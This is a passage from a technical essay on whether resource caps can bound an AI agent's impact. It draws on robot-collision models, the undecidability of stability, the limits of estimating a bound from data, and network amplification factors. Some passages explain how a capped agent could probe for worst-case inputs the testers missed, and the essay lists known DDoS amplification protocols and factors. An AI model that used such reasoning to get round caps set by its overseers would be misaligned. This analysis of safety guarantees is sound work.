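Zanella and colleagues derive speed limits from the same simple model of a collision that underlies ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people. A robot part of mass M moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m, which is at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them stands for the soft tissue. The tissue is under most stress at the moment when both masses move at the same speed, and by then it has absorbed

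E = ½ × M × m/(M + m) × v²

In their example, M is 3 kg, m is 1 kg and v is 1 metre per second. The robot arrives with 1.5 joules of kinetic energy, and at the moment of greatest compression both masses move at 0.75 metres per second. Together they still have 1.125 joules of kinetic energy, so the tissue has absorbed 0.375 joules, a quarter of the total.

That quarter applies only if the body part is free to recoil. If a hand is trapped against a table, the tissue absorbs all 1.5 joules. To see how this affects a cap, suppose the tissue has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and can tolerate 200 newtons. The peak force is √(2kE), so the tissue can safely absorb up to 0.4 joules.

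| | Free to recoil | Trapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak force at 1 metre per second | 194 newtons | 387 newtons |
| Highest safe energy for the robot | 1.6 joules | 0.4 joules |
| Highest safe speed | 1.03 metres per second | 0.52 metres per second |

With the same robot and meter, a cap of 1.5 joules is safe in one case and allows nearly twice the tolerable force in the other. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because it adjusts the force limits for sustained contact but has no separate model for a body part that can't move.

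The square root in the formula also means that halving the peak force requires cutting the energy to a quarter. The harm also depends on the object that makes contact. The same energy hurts far more through a needle than through a foam ball, so a cap calculated for a rounded gripper fails if the gripper is holding a screwdriver.

A robot has to move more slowly when it doesn't know what kind of contact is possible. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. If the only possible contact is with a hand that is free to recoil, the arm can move at 2.2 metres per second on average. If it might hit a face and might trap it, the limit drops to 0.10 metres per second. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) recovers some of the lost speed by changing the energy limit according to which body part is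 closest to the robot. But the guarantee then depends on a camera or another sensor identifying the body part correctly.

### A store of energy that the model leaves out

Suppose the robot has a cap of 0.4 joules, which is safe even for a trapped hand. It nudges a shelf, and a 10 kg box falls off the edge onto somebody's foot 1.5 metres below. The box lands with 147 joules, more than 360 times the cap.

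The shelf and the box are passive, and the theorem still holds. The only error was in the offset, which the modeller entered as zero instead of 147. The energy tank's readings could not have revealed this error, because the tank records only the energy the robot puts in. A tighter cap would not have helped much either, since a nudge of a hundredth of a joule may also tip the box.

A powered machine violates the theorem's assumption. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) assumes that inanimate environments are passive, which is reasonable for walls and tables. A conveyor belt is also inanimate, but if the robot bumps its start button, a 500-watt motor can deliver 30,000 joules in a minute and 1.8 million in an hour. Over an unlimited horizon, the belt's available storage is infinite. Over a fixed horizon, the modeller can still use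 a finite offset, equal to the motor's power times the length of the horizon, if they know the motor is there.

According to *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, a robot's contact with an active environment remains stable if the robot absorbs at least as much energy as the environment generates. This works for a small motor whose power has been measured, but gives no protection against a source of unknown size.

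### Computing the gain of a linear system

For a linear system, a computer can search for the storage function. Write the system as x′ = Ax + Bu with output y = Cx, where A, B and C are matrices, u is the agent's input and y is the effect that counts as impact. Try a storage function of the form S(x) = xᵀQx, where Q is an unknown symmetric matrix that never makes S negative. Slides from KU Leuven show how the dissipation inequality then becomes a condition on matrices. For a gain of γ, the condition is that the block matrix with rows

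[ AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC , QB ]

[ BᵀQ , −γ²I ]

never gives a positive number when one multiplies it by the same vector on both sides. Any Q that passes this test proves that

∫|y|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|u|² dt + x(0)ᵀQx(0)

The last term is the offset. The unknowns Q and γ² enter the condition linearly, so finding the smallest γ is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably.

The help desk example, where the backlog of x emails follows x′ = −x + u, is small enough to solve by hand. Q is a single number q, so the condition reduces to (2q − 1)γ² ≥ q². The smallest γ that satisfies it is 1, at q = 1. If the staff clear only a tenth of the backlog each day, the smallest γ is 10.

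Because these integrals contain squares, the cap on the total again needs to be paired with a rate limit. If an agent sends at most 3 emails a day and 30 in all, ∫u² dt is at most 3 × 30 = 90. If the backlog also starts at zero, ∫x² dt is at most 90 for the fast help desk and 9,000 for the slow one.

### Programs and neural networks

Much of a software agent's environment consists of other programs, and one can analyse a program's sensitivity from its code. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, Reed and Pierce (2010) include a sensitivity k in each function's type, which guarantees that the output changes by at most k times as much as the input. Sensitivities add when a program uses an input twice, so x + x has a sensitivity of 2. They multiply when one function feeds another, so tripling that result gives a sensitivity of 6. Reed and Pierce designed the system for differential privacy,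 which protects people's data by adding noise in proportion to a query's sensitivity.

Branches are harder to bound, because a program whose output jumps at a threshold, like the dam's light switch, has no finite sensitivity. But many programs branch without such a jump. Sorting a list involves many comparisons, and a tiny change in the data can reverse any of them. Yet if each entry changes by at most 0.1, the value at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 0.1. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) proves bounds for such programs by showing that the branches give the same output where the program switches between them, and then bounding the slope of each branch.

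The bound also depends on what counts as the output. In a road network, adding up to a minute to each road lengthens the fastest trip by at most one minute per road on the original route, but it can change the fastest route completely. A program that reports the travel time therefore has a useful bound, while one that sends a lorry along the fastest route may not.

The simplest bound for a neural network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix can stretch differences by at most the matrix's norm, and the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches differences. The product is always a valid Lipschitz constant for the network, but it is often much larger than the smallest valid one, the true constant. For example, a small block can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its true constant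 is 1, but each of its two matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2. For a stack of 20 such blocks, the true constant is still 1 but the product is about a million.

A matrix inequality like the one for linear systems gives a tighter bound, because it uses the fact that the slope of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For this block the bound is exactly 1. But the inequality grows with the number of neurons, so solving it for a large network takes a lot of computation. Another approach is to build the network so that no layer has a norm above 1, which keeps the constant of the whole network at or below 1 at any depth. The attention layers in language models would have to be changed to fit this scheme, because they multiply inputs by one another, so their sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs and has no global limit.

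This kind of certificate covers only the network. If the network is a learned world model, a small constant may only mean that the model amplifies inputs less than the real environment does, which is a known flaw of some AI weather models.

### No algorithm can always tell whether a finite factor exists

When these methods fail to find a bound, either there is none or the method was too weak. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell which, even for equations that use only addition and multiplication. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether such an algorithm exists and conjectured that it does not.

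A rest point of a system is Lyapunov stable if, for any chosen distance, the system stays within that distance of the point forever whenever it starts close enough. Korda considers homogeneous polynomial systems, in which multiplying the state by λ multiplies its rates of change by λ^D for a fixed degree D. An example is x′ = −x³, where doubling x makes it move eight times as fast.

For these systems, Korda's Lemma 1.5 shows that stability is a question about amplification. The resting point is stable exactly when there is a finite number C such that

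|Y(t)| ≤ C × |Y(0)|

for every starting state Y(0) and every later time t. The reason is that every trajectory has scaled copies. If some trajectory grows a thousandfold, so does a copy of it that starts a million times closer to rest, though it runs at a different speed. Suppose that every trajectory that starts within a distance η stays within a distance of 1. Then a trajectory that starts at η/2 can grow by a factor of at most 2/η, and because of the copies, so can every other.

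Suppose a resource cap limits the agent to one push of size R on the resting system. If C exists, the worst-case response is at most CR. If it doesn't, the worst-case response is infinite for every R above zero. So no algorithm can always determine from the coefficients of such a system whether any cap above zero would limit the impact of a push.

The proof turns computer programs into equations. It starts from a simple computer for which no algorithm can decide whether it ever halts on a given input n. A wrapper runs this computer on n for one step, then starts again and runs it for two steps, then three, and so on. The restarts end with the T-step run if the computer needs T steps to halt, and go on forever if it never halts.

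Korda then writes polynomial equations whose solutions imitate the wrapper. A rotating clock moves the computer's state back and forth between two sets of variables, and the force that pulls the variables to their correct values strengthens over time. This keeps the total error below a fixed limit even over infinitely many steps. Each restart also multiplies the trajectory's distance from rest by about 7.4. The system therefore has a finite C if and only if the computer halts, so a method for deciding stability would also solve the halting problem.

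The hardest part is that stability concerns every starting state, including those that don't correspond to any valid state of the computer. Korda deals with this by making every restart erase everything except the step budget, which rarely shrinks. From any starting state, a limited number of restarts then leads to a valid run with enough steps to finish.

Even a finite C can be too large to be useful. In this construction, a computer that halts after 100 steps goes through 100 restarts, which amplify a push by a factor of more than 10^86. No formula can compute a safe upper limit on C from the coefficients of every stable system. Such a limit would also cap the number of steps that a halting computer could take, and one could then solve the halting problem by running the computer for that many steps.

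The problem is undecidable even with the number of variables and the degree fixed. Korda's smallest undecidable case has five variables. Homogeneous systems with one or two variables are decidable, and the cases of three and four are open. Korda also formally proves the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but the formal proof doesn't include the reduction to five variables.

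In *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) lowered the degree needed for undecidability to three, provided the system has sufficiently many variables. Cubic terms are common in ordinary models, so we can't dismiss the problem as a feature of exotic equations.

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard method in industry. At each step, the controller plans the sequence of inputs that minimizes its objective within the system's limits, then applies only the first. Löfberg (2026) proves in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that no algorithm can always decide whether the controlled system returns to rest from every starting state. The problem is undecidable even if the controller plans only one step ahead. A separate construction shows that it is also undecidable with just three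 state variables and six inputs.

### What a search for certificates can still do

Shevchenko and colleagues study global asymptotic stability, which requires a system to be Lyapunov stable and to return to rest from every starting state. For homogeneous polynomial systems, an algorithm can confirm this property whenever it holds. Ahmadi and El Khadir had shown that every homogeneous polynomial system with this property has a certificate built from a polynomial that satisfies two explicit inequalities. Tarski's classical algorithm decides whether a suitable polynomial of a given degree exists, so a computer can try one degree after another until it finds a certificate.

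If the system isn't stable in this sense, the search never ends. A year without a result could mean that the certificate is one degree higher or that none exists. Shevchenko and colleagues establish this complete search only for global asymptotic stability. For Lyapunov stability alone, they prove that deciding whether a system is stable is at least as hard as the halting problem, but they give no search that always succeeds when it is.

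While searching for a certificate, a reviewer can also run simulations to search for a counterexample, which is a permitted push that leads to an impact above I. If one exists, a sufficiently precise simulation will eventually find it. The reviewer approves the cap if a certificate turns up first and rejects it if a counterexample does. If neither has turned up by the deadline, the reviewer has to treat the cap as unproven.

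The theorems rule out one algorithm that works for a whole class of systems, but they don't rule out a proof for any particular system. For x′ = −x³, for example, a one-line proof gives C = 1, because the distance from rest never grows. Linear systems can still be checked with the matrix inequality. Systems made by joining passive parts can also be checked, because Khong and van der Schaft show that two systems joined in a feedback loop are passive exactly when each of them is.

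They also concern unlimited time. Over a fixed horizon, and for a limited range of starting states, a computer can calculate, in short time steps, regions guaranteed to contain every trajectory. If these regions stay within the acceptable impact, the bound holds for that horizon. The regions tend to widen with each step, so over a long horizon they may be too wide to give the reviewer a useful answer.

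Engineers who use MPC rarely face the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary controller is stable, because they guarantee stability from the outset by constraining where each plan must end or penalising plans that end badly. This is a reason to design systems to be verifiable, though doing so helps only with the parts of an environment that someone can design.

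## Estimating a bound from data

When nobody can write down how an environment works, testers can try different inputs and measure the effects. These measurements can prove that the environment amplifies inputs strongly, but ruling out strong amplification also requires knowledge about the environment from another source.

### A thousand readings of zero

Suppose an agent can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the impact depends only on the dial. Testers try 1,001 evenly spaced settings (0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on) and measure zero impact every time. They would get the same readings whether the dial did nothing or the impact rose to 5 million dollars at 0.0005, halfway between the first two settings, and fell back to zero by 0.001. A spike of any height could fit between two tested settings, and testing more settings would only narrow the gaps.

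Measurements give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. If two settings 0.1 apart have impacts 0.3 apart, L is at least 3. More measurements can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. Data alone can therefore refute a claimed upper bound on L but can't establish one.

Now suppose the testers know in advance that L is 10. Every possible setting is within 0.0005 of one they tried, so the same readings, together with this value of L, prove that the impact can't exceed 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 anywhere.

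This proof becomes impractical with more dials. With ten dials, the same spacing requires 1,001^10 tests, or about 10^30, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion tests a second. The result would also be weaker, because the middle of a ten-dimensional cell is √10 times as far from the nearest tested point, so the hidden peak could reach 0.016. If we tolerate a peak a hundred times higher, the grid needs only 11 settings per dial, but that is still 26 billion tests. An agent that acts repeatedly has, in effect, a new set of dials at every step.

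An exception is when testers can try every input. If a dial has only 1,001 positions, they can test them all and leave no gaps between tested positions. But few interesting inputs are that simple. Lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 4 × 10^28 messages of 20 characters, and the same message may have different effects on different days.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) states that the same limit holds for noisy simulations, where one can't estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input. Despite its title, the paper constructs a lower confidence bound. For each candidate constant, it tests whether a function no steeper than that constant could have produced the measured averages, allowing for noise. The estimate is the smallest candidate that passes. At a 95% confidence level, the true constant is above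 this estimate at least 95% of the time.

Keslin proves that the test eventually rejects every candidate below the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, more than three runs at each input, and inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Because the estimate converges, Keslin suggests it may make sense to use it as a best guess, and to lower the confidence level if one wants it to overestimate more often. But lowering the confidence level raises the estimate by making the function follow the measured averages more closely, including their noise, and adds no information about the gaps between the sampled inputs.

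### What the common estimators assume

The simplest estimator is the largest slope between any two readings. The function x² has a true constant of 2 on the unit interval, and the 1,001 evenly spaced samples give an estimate of 1.999. For the dial with the hidden spike, they give zero. Some people multiply the largest slope by a safety factor, but this leaves the estimate for the dial at zero.

Wood and Zhang proposed a more careful method in 1996. They measure slopes between random pairs of nearby points, record the largest slope in each batch, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The distribution's upper end point is the estimate of L. This corrects for the gap between the largest slope in a sample and the true maximum, which is usually a little higher. For x², the batch maxima cluster just below 2, and the fit can extrapolate to 2. The method assumes that the sampled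 slopes are enough to infer how the steepest ones behave. If the steepest part of the function is a spike that no sampled pair has landed on, the estimate will not account for it.

Gaussian-process methods start from a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the function's values should agree at two inputs, depending on the distance between them. If the kernel makes the function likely to change smoothly over distances of about 0.1, then after a thousand readings of zero the method assigns almost no probability to a spike a thousandth wide. The resulting upper bound is tight and has a high stated confidence, but the kernel had practically excluded narrow spikes before anyone took a reading. People often tune the kernel to the same data, and a long row of zeros favours a very smooth one.

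### Certificates that need the constant first

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey methods that prove properties of unknown systems from measurements. More than 30 of the methods they review rely on some Lipschitz condition. Applied to impact, the usual rule is that a cap is safe if

largest measured impact + L × ρ ≤ I

where ρ is the greatest distance from any permitted input to the nearest tested one. This is the argument that limited the hidden peak to 0.005. If the tests cover the whole range and L is valid, the conclusion is certain, with no probability attached. Even some of the Gaussian-process methods in the survey add a Lipschitz bound to get a guarantee of this kind.

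The rule turns a bound on sensitivity into a bound on impact, so using it requires a sensitivity bound. Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025) acknowledge this in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*. They use noisy data to certify that a network of 10,000 oscillators is stable, and offer a guarantee with confidence level 1 "when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given". Samari and colleagues also require valid Lipschitz constants for such guarantees. They don't count how many methods take the constant as given and how many estimate it from data.

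If L is estimated from the same measurements, the rule can certify a harmful dial as harmless. With the thousand zeros, the largest measured impact and the largest measured slope are both 0, so the rule gives a bound of 0 + 0 × 0.0005 = 0, even though the dial still has a 5-million-dollar spike. The estimate of L is wrong because no measurement fell on the spike, which is also why the tests missed it, so the estimate can't reveal the gap in the tests.

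One way to get an upper bound on L is to assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose no measured slope between neighbouring settings exceeds 2, and the slope can change by at most 100 per unit of the dial. Neighbouring settings are 0.001 apart, so the true slope is at most 2 + 100 × 0.001 = 2.1 everywhere. This is a valid upper bound on L, but the testers must justify the 100, and they can't get it from the readings alone because a smooth bump between two settings can curve arbitrarily sharply. To estimate it from data, they would have to assume another constant, which would raise the same problem.

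Data alone can guarantee a bound on the sensitivity only in the limit of infinite data. Samari and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of random systems, but those bounds are asymptotic, meaning they become valid as the amount of data grows without end. Anyone setting a cap has a finite number of readings, so they also need some fact from outside the data that limits the sensitivity, such as a physical law or the way an engineer built the device.

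### Guarantees that allow a few exceptions

Scenario methods avoid the Lipschitz constant by promising less. Testers draw N behaviours independently at random and record the largest impact. They then claim that at most a small share ε of all behaviours would exceed this record, where the share is the chance that a new random draw does so. The probability that this claim is false is at most

(1 − ε)^N

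because the testers would have had to miss the dangerous share N times in a row. For ε = 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, they need 13,809 draws. The number is the same for one dial or ten thousand, and the impact can jump as abruptly as it likes.

Testers need more draws to fit several quantities to the data. Samari and colleagues give the sufficient number as (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + k), where δ is the chance of being wrong and k is the number of fitted quantities. Fitting both a gain and an offset with the same ε and δ takes about 31,600 draws. Greater confidence requires few extra draws, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing ε, the share of exceptions, from one in a thousand to one in a million requires a thousand times as many draws, and no finite number brings it to zero.

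Samari and colleagues warn that these methods can't exclude rare violations, which may be critical. Suppose one random behaviour in a million flips the light switch in the dam's control room. The 13,809 tests have a 1.4% chance of including such a behaviour. The testers can truthfully report that at least 99.9% of behaviours are harmless even though the agent can flood the valley.

### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

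The share ε depends on how the testers draw their samples. If the inputs during use come from the same source as the samples, disasters that are rare in the samples will also be rare in use. That assumption is reasonable for wind gusts or sensor noise, but it fails for an agent that chooses its inputs for their effects.

Suppose an agent can raise or lower the power draw of each of 10,000 electric heaters by 100 watts, and its impact is the change in the total load on the grid. Every pattern of changes uses the same amount of the capped resource. If testers choose up or down at random for each heater, most of the changes cancel out. A typical random pattern shifts the load by about 10 kilowatts, and the largest shift in a million such tests will be about 50 kilowatts. But turning every heater up shifts it by 1,000 kilowatts.

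A bound of 50 kilowatts therefore holds for more than 99.9999% of patterns, but the worst one exceeds it by a factor of 20. The chance of drawing that pattern at random is 1 in 2^10,000, so no realistic number of random tests would find it. An agent that wanted to overload the grid would try it first, and so would an agent with no bad intentions that was asked to warm up the houses quickly.

The agent also doesn't need to know the worst pattern beforehand. If it didn't know whether each control raised or lowered the load, it could change them one at a time and note the result. After 10,000 trials, it would know the worst pattern exactly. Rare inputs are hard to find by chance, but many leave clues, such as a response that grows as the input gets closer, a manual, or a wire that can be traced. Others leave no clues, such as a secret password, which is hard for both an agent and a tester to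 guess unless one of them can look it up.

A claim based on data has to specify which behaviours it covers. "Impact was below I in 99.9% of random tests" describes typical inputs, whereas the guarantee for a capped agent has to hold for any inputs the agent chooses, because the worst-case response ω(R) is the supremum over everything the agent might do with R.

Sampling the agent's own behaviour is an improvement because it includes the inputs the agent tends to choose. If 13,809 independent runs of the agent cause no harm, that is good evidence about the next run under the same conditions. But the evidence applies only to this agent with its current goal and knowledge of its surroundings. A new instruction, a model upgrade or a discovery about the wiring changes the distribution of inputs. A resource cap was attractive because it would hold without any trust in the agent's intentions, and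 relying on this kind of evidence gives up much of that advantage.

Testers can also search for harmful inputs deliberately, by following gradients or by having another agent search. This works far better than random sampling, and finding one harmful input is enough to reject a cap. But a failed search still gives only a lower bound on ω(R), and a more capable agent may later find an input the testers missed.

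### What structure can do

Some properties of an environment make it possible to bound the impact despite gaps between samples. One is monotonicity, which for the dials means that turning any dial up never reduces the impact. A single test with all ten dials at 1 then bounds the impact of every other setting, replacing 10^30 tests. Samari and colleagues report that monotonicity can remove the need for a Lipschitz constant in some methods, and they mention that it occurs in traffic networks and chemical reactions. For a safety test, the drawback is that this single test must use the most dangerous setting available.

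The worst-case response ω(R) is monotone, but this doesn't help testers much. To measure ω(R) at even one cap, they would already have to know which behaviour is the worst, which is what they are trying to find.

Linearity helps even more. If an environment responds to each input in proportion, and its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each, then a few measurements determine its response to every input, so an untested input can't produce an unexpected spike. In the heater example, testers who knew that the effects added up could measure each heater once and calculate the worst pattern without trying it.

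Noise complicates this, but a limit on the noise is enough to keep the method sound. Suppose a water level x follows

x(next) = a × x + b × u + w

where u is the input, a and b are unknown, and w is a disturbance of size at most W. Starting from zero, the testers apply an input of 1 and then nothing, and read levels of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33. The first reading puts b within W of 0.5. The second puts 0.5a within W of 0.4, and the third puts 0.4a within W of 0.33. For a between 0 and 1, the gain is b/(1 − a), so the guaranteed bound is the largest value of this that fits all three readings:

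| Assumed limit on the noise, W | Largest possible a | Guaranteed bound on the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | no value fits | none, because the data refute the assumption |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | none, because the gain may be infinite |

### A guaranteed gain from 18 seconds of data

In *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020) apply this idea to linear systems with many variables. From one recorded run and a limit on the noise, they describe the set of all linear systems that could have produced the data. They then use a matrix inequality, similar to the one for a system with known equations, to find an upper bound on the gain that holds for every system in the set, and therefore for the true system, which is in the set. The bound covers every possible input over an unlimited horizon,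 although the data come from one short run with an ordinary input.

Koch and colleagues tested the method on two water tanks. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second, and the second drains out. The input is the pump's voltage, and the outputs are the two water levels. In a first experiment, they found a steady state with a voltage of 6.8 and levels of 13.8 and 16.4. In the second, they varied the voltage around that state for 18 seconds and measured the levels every 0.4 seconds, which makes 45 steps. The gain compares the overall size of the deviations in level with that of the deviations in voltage, each calculated as the square root of a sum of squares over time.

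They obtained three figures for the gain:

| Method | Gain | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least-squares fit to the data | 5.20 | none |
| Physical equations with fitted parameters | 6.85 | none |
| Bound for all linear systems that fit, with noise of at most 0.008 | 7.92 | yes, if the assumptions hold |

If the largest acceptable deviation in level is 10, measured in the same way, the least-squares figure gives a cap of 10/5.20 = 1.92 on the voltage deviations. If the true gain is 6.85, that cap allows a level deviation of up to 13.2, while the cap of 1.26 from the guaranteed bound keeps it to 8.6 at most.

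The guarantee depends on four assumptions. One is that the input varies enough to reveal how the system responds. For example, a recording of a pump running at constant voltage doesn't show how the pump responds to changes in voltage. This assumption is a condition on the rank of a data matrix, and anyone can check it from the recording.

The noise limit is harder to justify. Koch and colleagues found no bound at 0.0077 or below, and they conclude that no linear system with a finite gain fits the data at that noise level. At 0.0115 or above, they again found no bound, because too many systems fit. They suggest that these results give a reasonable range for the noise. The data support the lower end of that range, because they rule out anything smaller, but nothing in the recording rules out noise above 0.0115. The bound of 7.92 comes from a noise limit just above the smallest one the data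 allow, so it is close to the most favourable figure available. Relying on it requires independent evidence about the noise, for example from the maker of the sensors.

Testers also need to know what to measure. In the tank experiment, the two levels describe the system's whole state. If testers can measure only some outputs, they need to know how many past steps determine the next output. Koch and colleagues report that the method worked very well in simulations when this number was exact and the system's size met a further condition, but gave no reasonable bounds when the number was too high. The method is therefore poorly suited to an environment with an unknown amount of hidden state.

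The bound relies mostly on the assumption that the system is linear, which is only approximately true of the tanks. Water drains at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, so the steady levels in the physical equations rise with the square of the voltage. The gain for small changes is therefore proportional to the pump's operating voltage. If 6.85 is right at a voltage of 6.8, the gain passes the "guaranteed" 7.92 once the voltage is about 16% higher, and reaches 13.7 at twice the voltage. This doesn't contradict Koch and colleagues, who claim the result only near the steady state. But an agent that controls the pump can turn it up, and we can't tell from 18 seconds of data around one setting what happens at another.

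## Testing the bound against open technical environments

The internet and public blockchains have no single owner and no fixed list of parts. Anyone can connect a new server to the internet or publish a new program on a blockchain without telling whoever wrote the world model. People also measure amplification in both, so we can compare the bounds they claimed with what happened next.

### Bandwidth amplification factors

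A server's reply can be much larger than the request that prompted it. Rossow, in *Amplification Hell* (2014), measured this with the bandwidth amplification factor:

factor = bytes in the reply / bytes in the request

If the metered input is bytes sent and the impact is bytes of reply traffic, the gain γ is the largest amplification factor of any server. Both counts leave out the headers that lower network layers add, so the factors stay valid if those layers change.

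The amplification factor matters for safety because some services send their reply to the return address in the request without checking it, so the traffic can reach someone who never asked for it.

Rossow measured 14 protocols, the sets of rules by which programs exchange messages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated most of the averages in an alert, CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, and added further protocols until December 2019:

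| Protocol | Use | Average factor, or range | Average for the worst tenth of servers | Listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTP | setting clocks | 556.9 | 4,670 | 2014 |
| CharGen | testing | 358.8 | not given | 2014 |
| QOTD | quote of the day | 140.3 | not given | 2014 |
| Quake 3 | games | 63.9 | 82.8 | 2014 |
| DNS, name servers | looking up web addresses | 54.6 | 98.3 | 2014 |
| SSDP | finding devices | 30.8 | 75.9 | 2014 |
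| DNS, open resolvers | looking up web addresses | 28.7 | 64.1 | 2014 |
| Kad | file sharing | 16.3 | 22.7 | 2014 |
| SNMP v2 | monitoring devices | 6.3 | 11.3 | 2014 |
| Steam | games | 5.5 | 14.7 | 2014 |
| BitTorrent | file sharing | 3.8 | 10.3 | 2014 |
| NetBIOS | names on local networks | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2014 |
| RIPv1 | routing | 131.24 | not given | 2015 |
| Portmap | finding services | 7 to 28 | not given | 2015 |
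| mDNS | finding devices | 2 to 10 | not given | 2015 |
| LDAP | directories | 46 to 55 | not given | 2016 |
| CLDAP | directories | 56 to 70 | not given | 2017 |
| TFTP | file transfer | 60 | not given | 2017 |
| Memcached | speeding up websites | 10,000 to 51,000 | not given | 2018 |
| WS-Discovery | finding devices | 10 to 500 | not given | 2019 |

Rossow's other three protocols belonged to networks of infected computers, with averages from 36 to 45.4.

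A guarantee can't rest on average amplification, because whoever sends the request also chooses the server. The worst tenth of NTP servers amplified requests by an average factor of 4,670, more than eight times the average for all NTP servers, so at least one server matched or exceeded that factor. Among the 34 CharGen servers in Rossow's sample, the most common factor was 74, the average was 358.8 and the highest was 1,472.

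### A record that kept rising

Rossow described the list of protocols as non-exhaustive, and later entries far exceeded the earlier maximum. The highest amplification figure rose from 4,670 in 2014 to 51,000 in 2018. Forster, in *CVE-2022-26143*, then reported a ratio of 4,294,967,296 to 1 for a type of office telephone system.

That last ratio counts packets, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. In bytes, Forster gives 2,200,288,816 to 1. Both are theoretical maxima, and Shadowserver's *CVE-2022-26143* (2022), a notice from a non-profit security group, also calls the packet ratio "potential". Both also depend on the time horizon. The full reply would take roughly 14 hours to send at 80,000 packets a second, so over one hour the packet ratio is 288 million to 1.

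Suppose an operator had capped an agent at 1,000 bytes of requests and used the highest amplification factor known at the time as γ. The calculated maximum would have been 4.67 million bytes of replies in 2014, 51 million in 2018 and 2.2 trillion in 2022. A safety factor of ten on the 2014 figure would have been too small by 2018, and a safety factor of a thousand would have been enough until 2022, when it would have been too small by a factor of about 470.

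Much of this rise came from people discovering amplifiers that already existed. TFTP, for example, dates from the early 1980s but entered CISA's list only in December 2017. The largest amplification factor on the list is therefore a lower bound on the largest that exists, and we can't tell from the list how far apart the two are.

More scanning would not have fixed this, since random samples easily miss rare amplifiers. For most of the network services, Rossow scanned a random sample of one million of the 2.6 billion addresses. Forster counted about 2,600 wrongly configured telephone systems, or about one per million addresses. A sample of one million would have had a 37% chance of missing them all, and a scan that did reach one would have recorded nothing unusual unless it tested the right service.

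Reasoning from the rules of a protocol can fail too. Rossow left out every protocol that runs over TCP, which opens each connection with an exchange of short messages, because the server's first reply is no larger than the message it answers. That is correct for TCP as written, but it considers only the two ends of a connection and leaves out middleboxes, the firewalls and filters between them. Buchet and Pelsser (2025), in *A Study of Deployed Defenses Against Reflected Amplification Attacks in QUIC*, cite a 2021 paper by Bock and colleagues on amplification over TCP by middleboxes.

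### A limit written into a standard

Engineers can write a limit into the rules instead of looking for the largest factor. QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic that most major browsers support, has such a limit. Under its standard, *RFC 9000* (Iyengar and Thomson, eds., 2021), a server that has not yet confirmed that an address belongs to the sender may send at most three times as much data to that address as it has received from it.

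If every server obeys, an agent that sends R bytes can cause at most 3R bytes of traffic to unconfirmed addresses. Unlike most bounds in an open environment, this one doesn't depend on the number of servers. However the agent splits its R bytes, each server may return at most three times the bytes it receives, so the total is still at most 3R. New servers can therefore join without weakening the bound, as long as they obey too.

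QUIC's designers needed several attempts to find the right unit for the limit. *On the Interplay between TLS Certificates and QUIC Performance* (Nawrocki, Tehrani and colleagues, 2022) reports that drafts from early 2018 limited the server to three packets, and later drafts limited it to three times the bytes received. A packet limit bounds the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received only if reply packets have a maximum size and requests have a minimum size. Nawrocki and colleagues found little discussion of why the number is three, and a question about it on the standards body's mailing list had gone unanswered.

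### Whether deployed servers obey

Nawrocki and colleagues tested 272,000 QUIC services, which they found by starting from a list of a million popular domains. With an opening message of 1,362 bytes, close to what browsers send:

- 61% of connections exceeded the limit in the first exchange, mostly by less than a factor of two.
- 38% needed extra exchanges, mainly because the server's first reply was too large to send within the limit.
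- Under 1% finished in a single exchange within the limit, which is what the designers of QUIC wanted to be normal.

A server may exceed the limit because its first reply normally includes the certificates that prove its identity. In the study, 35% of the sets of certificates were too large for the limit even with the largest common browser message. Compression would have brought 99% of the sets under the limit, but not all software supports it.

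Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for others, ran 96% of the services that exceeded the limit. Its servers added 2,462 bytes of padding but didn't count them when checking against the limit, so the actual amplification factor exceeded three. Cloudflare replied that it padded the messages deliberately to speed up connections, and that the factor is still bounded because it does so only once per connection. That is fair, but the bound is then set by Cloudflare instead of the standard.

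The results were worse when the client never answered, because servers then resent their data. The standard counts repeats towards the limit, but traffic from Meta's servers reached 45 times the assumed size of the request. Meta changed its servers after Nawrocki and colleagues reported the problem, and by October 2022 the average was about 5, still above the limit of 3.

Buchet and Pelsser repeated the test in March 2024 on about 450,000 addresses in the older IPv4 system and 2.9 million in the newer IPv6 system:

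| | IPv4 | IPv6 |
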